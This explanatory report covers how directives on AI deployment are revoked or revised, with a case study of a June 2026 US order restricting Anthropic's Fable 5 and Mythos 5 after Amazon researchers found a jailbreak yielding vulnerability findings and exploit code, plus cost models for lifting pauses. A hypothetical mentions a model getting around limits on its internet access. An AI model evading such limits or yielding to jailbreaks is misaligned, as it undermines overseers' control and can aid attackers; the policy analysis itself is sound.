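# Reversing and revising high-stakes directives: credibility, records and procedure for AI labs

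## What a directive is and the ways to undo one

A directive is an instruction from someone with authority that others must carry out. Governments issue directives to agencies and companies, boards issue them to executives, and managers issue them to staff. This report covers directives that change how a company trains, releases or offers an AI system. The companies that build the most capable systems, usually known as labs, receive some of these directives from governments. They also issue many themselves and take back a good number of them. Taking back a directive is harder than issuing it, since by then other people have spent money, changed plans or rewritten software because of it.

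Authority separates a directive from advice. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer for the US Congress, that a president's written orders directing the government have the force of law only if they rest on a power that the Constitution or Congress gives the president. In a lab, authority comes from the company's charter, its safety policy and the duties it has assigned to particular people. An engineer who writes "we should turn this off" in a chat channel is giving an opinion, but the same words from the person in charge of the live service that night may well be an order.

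The running example is an invented lab. At six on a Friday evening, its head of safety learns that ordinary customers can get the newest model to write working attack code. She orders that only customers the lab has vetted may use the model's coding tools. The deployment manager writes up her order as a change request. The engineer on call for the live systems edits the access settings, and at 6.40 the servers begin rejecting coding requests from unvetted customers. At nine, a cloud company that resells the model makes the same change on its own machines. On Monday at ten, with a new filter in place, the head of safety lifts the restriction.

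Her order's decision chain is the people and systems it passed through, from her desk to the reseller's servers. People in a decision chain interpret orders as well as passing them on. Richards recounts that after President Trump issued an order on "sanctuary" jurisdictions (places that limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement), the attorney general issued a memorandum that arguably narrowed it. A federal appeals court refused to defer to the memorandum because it was inconsistent with the order's text, bound no other agency and looked like a response to the lawsuit.

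A revision is any later change to a directive, whether it narrows, widens, suspends, replaces or ends it. A reversal is a revision that ends the directive or orders the opposite. The head of safety reversed the directive on Monday. If she had let universities back in on Saturday, that would have been a revision but not a reversal.

### The orders that change an AI deployment

Six kinds of directive are common. A release makes a model available, to everyone or to a chosen group. A restriction leaves the model running but limits who may use it, for what purpose or how much. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. A withdrawal takes the model out of service. A pause in training stops the computation that is producing a new model, usually without affecting models already in use, and an order to resume starts it again. Several of these undo one another, so a new directive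 can also be a reversal, as when an order to resume training reverses an earlier pause.

Governments mostly issue restrictions. In January 2025, for example, the US Department of Commerce issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). A government can also restrict particular models, as one did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the next section covers in full. Inside a lab, the board can hold back a major release or overrule the chief executive, who decides on launches, withdrawals and long pauses. A safety team can restrict or block a model if the company has given it that power, but in some companies it can only make recommendations. The on-call engineer usually has the narrowest authority but can act fastest, rolling back a faulty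 version within minutes and explaining the decision afterwards.

### Seven ways for an order to end

"The order is no longer in effect" can describe seven different events. The table runs each of them through the invented lab.

| Way out | In the invented lab | Does the old state return? | Does the change reach back in time? | Who hears of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | On Monday the head of safety cancels Friday's order | Only as far as the cancelling order restores it | Normally not | Whomever the issuer tells |
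| Amendment | On Saturday she lets universities back in | In part | No | Those who read the new text |
| Suspension | She lifts the restriction for two weeks of tests | Yes, until the restriction comes back | No | The people who heard on Friday, who now also need the end date |
| Replacement | She swaps the restriction for a limit on program length | No, a new state begins | No, but having obeyed the old order may not be enough | Those who must obey the new order, which should name the old one |
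| Expiry | Friday's order carried an end time of Monday at ten | As with revocation | No | Nobody afresh: the date stood in the first order |
| Annulment | A court, or the lab's board, finds that she lacked the power | As a rule, yes | It can, to the order's first day | The parties, then anyone who reads the ruling |
| Disregard | The engineer turns the tools back on and nobody cancels the order | In fact yes, on paper no | No | Perhaps nobody |

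Most of these answers come from public law, where legislators and judges have had to work them out. A lab has no background rules like these unless it writes them.

Revoking a directive can leave it unclear whether the rule it replaced comes back. Under the UK's *Interpretation Act 1978*, which sets out how to read other statutes, repealing a repeal does not restore the original law unless Parliament adds words to revive it. Suppose that before Friday the lab had capped unvetted customers at one hour of coding tools a day, and that Friday's order replaced the cap. An engineer who reads "restriction lifted" on Monday could reasonably restore the cap or leave the tools uncapped. Under the British rule, the cap would not return unless the head of safety explicitly reinstated it.

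American presidents have revoked revocations too. In 1992 George H. W. Bush made most federal contractors post a notice that employees need not join a union. Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in 2009. A revocation can also leave part of a directive in place. When the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the Department of Commerce, rescinded most of a 2024 rule on firearms in 2025, it largely restored the earlier controls but kept the new product codes, according to Thomson Reuters' *BIS issues firearms final rule* (2025).

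An amendment keeps the order in force but changes what it requires. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the same bureau moved certain semiconductor exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still have to apply for a licence, but they are more likely to get one.

Aviation regulators have the clearest procedure for replacing a directive. An airworthiness directive orders aircraft owners to correct an unsafe condition. EASA, the European regulator, supersedes one when complying with it can no longer ensure adequate safety. The new directive has a new number and binds even owners who did everything the old one required. The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that in the United States, the new directive identifies the one it replaces, which then no longer applies. The British statute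 prevents a gap between old and new laws by keeping a repealed law in force until its substitute takes effect. Without such a rule, if the invented lab cancelled its restriction at ten and introduced the limit on program length at noon, it would have no limit for two hours.

A suspension sets an order aside for a time, and the danger is that the order can return automatically when that time ends. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export restrictions to any firm at least half owned by restricted companies. Six weeks later, in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, it suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and wrote the return of the restrictions into the same document. Without a further decision, they would have returned on 10 November 2026. The bureau has since moved the end of the suspension to 10 January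 2027, according to PRIA's *Feds Slash Firearm Export License Rules for U.S. Makers*. Suspending a rule can also be legally difficult. The Congressional Research Service, in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, notes that US agencies may postpone a rule's effective date while a court reviews it, but that courts have rejected attempts to use this power to delay compliance with rules already in effect.

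Expiry needs no decision on the day, which makes it appealing but also easy to miss. The British statute treats the end of a temporary law the same as a repeal. French law recognises expiry on an event as well as on a date. For example, a circular explaining a statute lapses when the statute does.

### Reaching back in time

French administrative law has separate words for two things that English speakers tend to call "withdrawing" a decision. *Abrogation* ends the decision for the future, while *retrait* erases it from the start. The law limits *retrait* because it upsets what people have built on a decision (*Sortie de vigueur des actes administratifs unilatéraux*, Revue générale du droit, 2020). If a decision gave someone rights and was lawful, the authority cannot erase it unless the beneficiary asks. If it was unlawful, the authority has four months from signature to erase it, with exceptions,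 notably for fraud. Similarly, a repeal in British law does not, by default, affect what people did, earned or owed under the old law, including penalties for breaking it.

The invented lab faces this question on Monday because on Saturday it closed the account of a customer who had evaded Friday's restriction. If Monday's order applies only from Monday on, the account stays closed, because the customer broke a rule that was in force at the time. If it erases Friday's order, the lab has punished the customer for breaking a rule now treated as never having existed. The wording "Restriction lifted" does not settle which applies, and the customer's lawyer could use that to contest the closure.

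Annulment is the usual way to erase a directive, but who it protects varies. *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the traditional view that a US court that vacates a regulation nullifies the regulation itself, so the agency can't enforce it against anyone. An injunction instead binds people, ordering the parties to a lawsuit to do something or to stop. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit and cast doubt on broad vacatur without ruling on it. A lab that reads in the news that a court has "blocked" an order should therefore find out how, because an injunction won by a competitor may leave the order in force against everyone else.

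Courts can also annul the reversal of a decision. When a French judge annuls the *retrait* of a decision that gave someone rights, the original decision takes effect again from the date of the judgment, and the authority does not get another four months to withdraw it.

### Disregard, and the duty to tell people

The AI Diffusion Rule is an example of an order that its issuer stopped applying without ending. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Department of Commerce told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and announced its rescission in a press release. A year later the rule was still law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the planned rescission was not yet a final act, but that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself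 a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. On 26 February 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the White House a final rule for review, intended to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, but it had withdrawn the draft by mid-March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

This was open disregard of the directive, announced in a press release. The engineer who quietly switches the coding tools back on creates a worse problem, because the head of safety still believes a restriction is protecting the public when there isn't one.

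Some legal systems make notice a condition of an order's existence. French general rules take effect the day after publication and individual decisions on notification, according to course notes from Université Paris 1. According to the Les Carrés Rouge textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général*, a circular that a French ministry fails to post on the official website can count as repealed, and posting it later does not revive it. American law is looser. Executive orders must be published in the Federal Register unless they lack general applicability and legal effect or bind only federal agencies and staff, and Richards cites a scholar who argues that a president can avoid this duty by giving the document another name.

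### Three meanings of "reversible"

People defend risky decisions by calling them reversible, and they may mean any of three things.

A decision is legally reversible if someone has the authority to undo it. A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, without consulting anyone. Once Congress has written the order's terms into a statute, as it did with certain sanctions on Russia, the president must follow the statute's procedure to undo them.

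An order is reversible in practice if undoing it restores the earlier state of affairs. President Obama ordered the closure of the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, and the Congressional Research Service concluded from the case that an executive order alone does not always achieve its aim. The opposite happened with the AI Diffusion Rule, where practice changed within days but the law did not. For AI, the clearest irreversible act is publishing a model's weights. The lab has full authority to revoke the release the next morning, but every copy already downloaded will keep working. In the invented lab, Monday's order restores access to the coding tools, but the lab cannot retrieve the attack code that customers obtained before Friday evening.

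The remaining sense of reversibility concerns cost. A decision may be reversible in law and in practice and still cost more to undo than anyone will pay, or leave costs with people who had no say in it. If a customer spent the weekend moving to a competitor's model, Monday's order restores access but doesn't make up for the work of moving. Official estimates can miss such costs. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that suspending its ownership rule for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications, saving about 120 hours of form-filling at roughly half an hour each. That estimate leaves out what exporters had already spent on finding out who owns their customers, and what they would spend on starting again when the rule returned.

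A lab that calls Friday's restriction "fully reversible" is probably right about the law, mostly right about the practice and guessing about the cost.

### Auditability

Auditability is an outsider's ability to establish who ordered what, when, on what grounds, and what happened next, without having to take the issuer's word for it. The outsider may be a regulator, a court, a customer or a journalist.

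A customer of the invented lab can see that the coding tools failed from 6.40 on Friday evening and worked again on Monday. If the lab's status page reads "degraded performance", the customer cannot tell whether a safety order or a broken server caused the failure, let alone who gave the order or why. The lab may have excellent internal records, perhaps even an append-only log, where staff can add entries but nobody can alter one unnoticed. Such records document the decision, but it is not auditable until an outsider can inspect them and check them against something else.

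Even a public order from a large government department can leave unclear whether a rule has ended. The Commerce Department issued two versions of its May 2025 press release on the AI Diffusion Rule. It wrote in the PDF, dated 12 May, that it had "initiated" a rescission, and on the web page, dated 13 May, that it had "announced" one. An exporter could read the PDF as the start of a procedure and the web page as the end of the rule. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the rescission counted as a rule. GAO sent questions to the department in December, received its answer at the end of January and published its decision on 12 May 2026.

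## A government order from issue to withdrawal: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a private letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Eighteen days later the department withdrew the order, also by private letter. The public knows about the letters only through Anthropic, reporters who saw copies, and officials, most of whom would not give their names. These sources contradict one another on several important points.

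### The week before the order

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past them with a jailbreak (a way round such safeguards) would still reach only harmless material (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

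A week earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could show the government a new model up to thirty days before release. The law firm commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had sixty days to devise a classified test of which models the arrangement covers, so Fable 5 came out before the test was due.

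Accounts differ on whether the government had cleared Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested the model with the government and received approval to deploy it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had announced the release several times and the government had not objected. Officials complained that Anthropic had not waited for a clearinghouse planned under the executive order, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The order was voluntary, so Anthropic had no obvious duty to wait, but the lack of an objection did not amount to approval.

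The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers, found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

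### Friday 12 June

Officials say that they spent hours asking Anthropic for help. People close to Anthropic say that the company got an ultimatum.

According to the government, officials took Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency, which saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. The officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Amodei refused and that the administration imposed controls reluctantly. *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, in Hindustan Times, quotes a senior official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

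A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Another denied to Politico that there had been any begging or any request to work together. Amodei did join three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, and argued that the bypass was narrow.

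In both accounts, officials wanted the models offline and Amodei argued with them. The claim that he declined to fix the bypass is harder to support. Anthropic's eventual fix was a newly trained classifier, which probably no one could have built and tested in an afternoon. If the deadline really was ninety minutes, withdrawing the model was the only practical way to meet the demand to fix or withdraw it. Still, Anthropic could have taken the model down voluntarily while it looked into the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

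The letter arrived at 5.21 pm. It covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Although the order did not cover American customers, it led to the complete withdrawal that officials had been seeking all day. The public record does not show whether Lutnick chose the wording for that purpose.

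Customers had no warning. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to look for internal tools that called the models automatically, since a business could depend on Fable 5 even if no employee had opened it.

### What the letter contained and left out

The Commerce Department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips going to China. Bloomberg News saw the letter to Anthropic, and The Straits Times carries its account in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model "until further notice".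 Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

He cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

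Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Customers also use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy, and the department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, that this kind of remote access is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied to every foreign person.

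Lutnick named the danger of foreign military use but gave no facts to support it. This explains why Reuters led its report with the feared diversion to foreign military intelligence, while Bloomberg, reporting on the same letter, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic complained that the letter had no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The order applied "until further notice", which gave Anthropic no end date and no indication of what it would have to do to get the order lifted.

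Officials may have had another reason for the order. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. Proof of such use would greatly strengthen the case for the order.

### How serious was the bypass?

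Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it named, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

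Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but outside experts gave it some support. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the model what any defender would ask. On 14 June, more than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so.

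The government was probably worried that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a much stronger model and might get further next time, so it would have mattered little to officials that a weaker model could produce the same output. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not worry the government in the same way because they did not reach the level of Mythos. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that officials feared the release would lead to jailbreaks giving users the dangerous capabilities Anthropic had warned about.

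Anthropic judged the bypass by the harm it made possible, while the government seems to have treated it as a warning about the safeguards. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the harm but weak evidence about the safeguards. To settle the question about the safeguards, somebody would have to extend Amazon's method and see whether it reached anything that only Mythos can do. Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but it expects that somebody eventually will.

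### The withdrawal, in two steps

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and the two sides talked almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. More than a hundred US companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had stronger safeguards, presumably because anyone could sign up for it.

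On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. He wrote that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government to address the risks", according to the New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Access to Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique, and it says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, an older model, and tells the user. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic published neither the rate of false alarms nor the set of attempts behind the 99% figure. That figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so a variation might get past the classifier more often.

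Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had also examined the safeguards. Anthropic says they tested both the old and the new ones and agreed that these were "extraordinarily strong".

Lutnick's letter listed three commitments: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement adds early government access to important new models and their safeguards, rapid notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing capacity for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. Spencer Fane points out that the precise terms remain undisclosed.

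The department also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane found no criteria in the letter for reimposing it, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The withdrawal let the same people use Fable 5 as before the order, but it did not restore much else, so Bove is only partly right to describe the result as a return to the earlier position. The classifier now blocks more legitimate work, Anthropic has obligations to the government that it did not have on 9 June, and the government could reimpose the order. On 30 June, after the controls on both models had been lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's other partners at home and abroad.

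### An error, a bargain or a repair?

The withdrawal could mean that the order was a mistake, that the government and Anthropic made a deal, that Anthropic fixed a real fault, or some combination of these. The explanation matters to the next lab that receives such a letter, because it would respond to a mistake with evidence, to a fault by fixing it, and to a bargaining position with concessions.

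Lutnick described a repair, and the sequence of events partly supports him. Within days of the order, Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return, and it returned after Anthropic built a fix. But if CAISI really considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is less clear what needed repairing. The new classifier also doesn't readily explain the partial withdrawal of 26 June, which concerned Mythos 5 and depended on who the users were. The record lacks a dated test report in which CAISI ran the same attacks against the old and new safeguards, with a pass mark chosen in advance. If only the new safeguards passed, Anthropic repaired a fault, but if the old ones passed too, the order is hard to defend.

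The commitments look more like a bargain. Early access to future models and computing capacity for government research do nothing to block the technique that Amazon found. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Dated drafts of the commitments would help show whether the department had satisfactory test results and still waited for Anthropic to promise more, which would mean it was bargaining.

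Showing that the order was an error would require the government's own comparison of Fable 5 with other models, made before 5.21 pm on 12 June. Anthropic's later tests suggest that such a comparison would have shown little unusual in Amazon's results, but the NSA may have seen something worse. No official in the published accounts conceded a mistake, and the government did not disown the order, since it reserved the right to reimpose it.

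The public evidence best fits the explanation that the government withdrew the order as part of a bargain that included a repair. Judging whether the order was also a mistake would require material that the government has not released.

### The proposal to score jailbreaks

Neither side had an agreed way of saying how bad the jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun drafting one. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

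- **Capability gain:** how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily somebody could find or learn the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain. It might well score high on ease of weaponisation, because jailbreaks that work on the first or second try do, and Anthropic itself had told officials that this one was relatively simple. The June proposal doesn't say who assigns the four scores or how to weight them. Two parties who disagreed in June could therefore have used it and still disagreed, though they would have known which score they disagreed about.

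Anthropic has said that it will start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak scored in the most severe class, and that it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The government did not promise to consult the scale before issuing another order.

### What came out later, and what an auditor could reconstruct

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in June, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. It asked the court to annul the order and stop its enforcement, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. After the order was withdrawn on 30 June, there was little enforcement left to stop.

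According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. He denied that it was "based on a phone call" and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks, adding that CAISI, rather than his bureau, makes such assessments. He expected more rules on releasing frontier models. In the meantime, he said, companies that ignore the voluntary arrangement know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal". Spencer Fane, writing on 17 July, still found no industry-wide standard or transparent process.

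In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress put twelve questions to Lutnick. They asked, among other things, who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same capability, when officials first contacted Anthropic, whether they had asked it to pause voluntarily, and what criteria would end the order. The table compares questions like these with the public record.

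| Question | What public documents and reporting establish | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| When did the order take effect? | Anthropic received it at 5.21 pm, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm | When each cloud company cut off access |
| Who decided? | Lutnick signed, without a review by other agencies | Who proposed an export control, and who approved it in the White House |
| On what evidence? | Anthropic's summary of Amazon's report, and its own tests | The NSA's review, CAISI's evaluation before the order, and any evidence of Chinese use |
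| Could Anthropic have avoided it? | Two conflicting accounts, mostly from unnamed people | Notes of the calls, or a written demand |
| Did the fix work? | Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the one technique | The test set, the false-alarm rate and CAISI's results |
| On what terms did it end? | Three commitments and a reserved right, as quoted from the letter | The full commitments, and what would count as breaking them |

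An auditor could thus establish nearly all the dates but hardly any of the reasons. Even simple facts have changed as one account borrows from another. Anthropic's source told Axios that the ninety-minute deadline came by telephone at 1 pm, more than four hours before the letter, but Spencer Fane's commentary describes it as the time allowed for complying with the letter. CyberScoop reported Anthropic's "over 99%" as 99.9%, which changes the claim from fewer than one attempt in a hundred getting through to at most one in a thousand.

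## Deciding whether to reverse

Anthropic and the government spent much of June 2026 arguing about how dangerous one jailbreak was. Even a complete answer would not have told them when to lift the order, because that also depended on what each day without the models cost and on what more testing could reveal. Anyone deciding whether to reverse a directive needs to take five steps:

1. State what the directive was meant to prevent, precisely enough that somebody could check whether it can still happen. In the invented lab, the head of safety wanted to stop unvetted customers from getting working attack code. "To keep the model safe" would be too vague to test.
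2. List what people have learned since the order, and turn it into a probability, *p*, that the danger is still real.
3. Estimate the cost of each further day in force. This includes lost sales, but also harm to people who would have put the model to good use, such as security staff looking for flaws in their own software.
4. Estimate the cost of lifting the order wrongly, including the damage, the work of imposing the order again and the loss of credibility.
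5. Ask what the lab could learn by waiting, how long that would take and how often the answer would be wrong.

The lab then calculates the expected loss from each option and chooses the option with the lowest. It should leave out what it has already spent on the order, since no option recovers that.

### A pause with a three-day test

Suppose the invented lab pauses a training run because the new model got around the limits on its internet access. Engineers have since tightened the controls, and the lab must decide whether to resume. Each day of the pause costs 4 units (a unit might be $100,000). Resuming while the danger is real costs 200 units. A three-day test would catch a real danger 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

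If the lab resumes now, it loses 200 units with probability *p*, or 200*p* on average. If it tests first, it pays 12 units for the three days and still misses one real danger in ten, so the average cost is 12 + 20*p*. Testing is cheaper when

12 + 20*p* < 200*p*, which means *p* > 12/180, or about 6.7%.

If *p* is 20%, the average loss is 40 units from resuming now and 16 from testing first. If *p* is 2%, the average loss is 4 units from resuming now and 12.4 from testing first.

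The lab only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 6.7%. If one engineer estimates 1% and another 30%, and the lab trusts them equally, it can use the average, 15.5%, and run the test. Averaging works here because both costs rise linearly with *p*.

More generally, if each day of testing costs *c*, the test takes *t* days and catches a share *d* of real dangers, and a wrong decision to resume costs *L*, then testing is cheaper when *p* exceeds *ct*/(*dL*). The table changes one assumption at a time.

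| Change to the example | Resume now | Test first | Testing is cheaper when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200*p* | 12 + 20*p* | 6.7% |
| The test catches half of real dangers | 200*p* | 12 + 100*p* | 12% |
| The test catches one in five | 200*p* | 12 + 160*p* | 30% |
| The test takes ten days | 200*p* | 40 + 20*p* | 22% |
| Nobody can repair the harm, so the loss is 2,000 | 2,000*p* | 12 + 200*p* | 0.67% |
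| Safe parts of the training resume during the test, so a day costs 1 | 200*p* | 3 + 20*p* | 1.7% |

A weak test raises the threshold, but it doesn't make resuming safer. At a *p* of 20%, a lab whose test catches one danger in five loses an average of 40 if it resumes and 44 if it tests. The test isn't worth running, and the lab should look for a better one or a way to remove the danger.

By contrast, if resuming could lead to irreparable harm, such as the theft of the model's weights, a one-in-a-hundred chance of it is enough to justify the test. The figure of 2,000 for the loss is arbitrary, and people will argue about it. They can instead work out how large the loss would have to be to justify the test. At a *p* of 1%, it would have to exceed about 1,330 units.

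The calculation so far leaves out what happens when the test finds a problem. Suppose a repair then takes ten days, costs 40 units and always works. Testing first now costs 12 + 56*p*, and the threshold rises to 8.3%. The lab could also skip the test and start the repair immediately, for 40 units. To minimise cost, it should resume if *p* is below 8.3%, test if *p* is between 8.3% and 50%, and start the repair immediately if *p* is higher.

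If *p* was 20% before the test, a clean result lowers it to about 2.4%, which is low enough to resume. Repeating the test would probably miss the same things, so a second test is worth considering only if it checks for the danger in a different way.

### Keeping an option open

Resuming paused work may have results that a lab can't undo, while staying paused leaves it free to resume later. Economists call the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible step quasi-option value. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. The standard example is wild land, which an owner can preserve now and build on later but can't restore to wilderness after building. Waiting can therefore be right even when building now looks profitable on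 average.

A pause has option value only if someone investigates during it. At a *p* of 10%, resuming now has an expected loss of 20 units. Waiting three days without testing and then resuming raises the loss to 32, because the delay adds 12 and the lab learns nothing. Testing during those three days reduces the loss to 14. The information is therefore worth 18 units, which exceeds the 12 lost to the delay.

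The argument also fails when the delay does lasting harm. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it is supposed to prevent. If hospitals use a withdrawn model to find flaws in their own software, an attack that gets through during the delay can do harm as permanent as an attack the model might have helped someone carry out. In the example, suppose three more days would make the lab lose its place in a rented data centre, a permanent loss of 60 units. The loss from testing first is then 72 + 20*p*, so *p* has to exceed 40% for the test to be worthwhile.

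Waiting is less useful when the lab can stop again before any harm is done. The lab might then learn more from a small, closely watched restart than from three more days of tests. The 26 June exemption for Mythos 5, which gave trusted partners access first, could have been such a restart if somebody was studying how they used the model.

The theory is less clear-cut for choices of degree, such as how much of the training to resume, than for all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to give up benefits now for benefits later. A lab that would go bankrupt during a long pause is in roughly that position.

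### Separate thresholds for imposing and lifting

Estimates of *p* change as reports come in. If the lab imposes a restriction whenever *p* is above 10% and lifts it below 10%, small changes around that figure will switch the restriction on and off. A thermostat avoids this by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

Firms do something similar when they invest. In *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), a firm buys equipment when the value of having more rises above one level, sells when that value falls below a lower level, and does nothing in between.

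Suppose the invented lab imposes a restriction when *p* rises above 10% and lifts it only when *p* falls below 4%. Over ten days, the two rules give these results:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of *p* (%) | 5 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| One threshold, 10% | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | off | off | off |
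| Two thresholds, 10% and 4% | off | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off |

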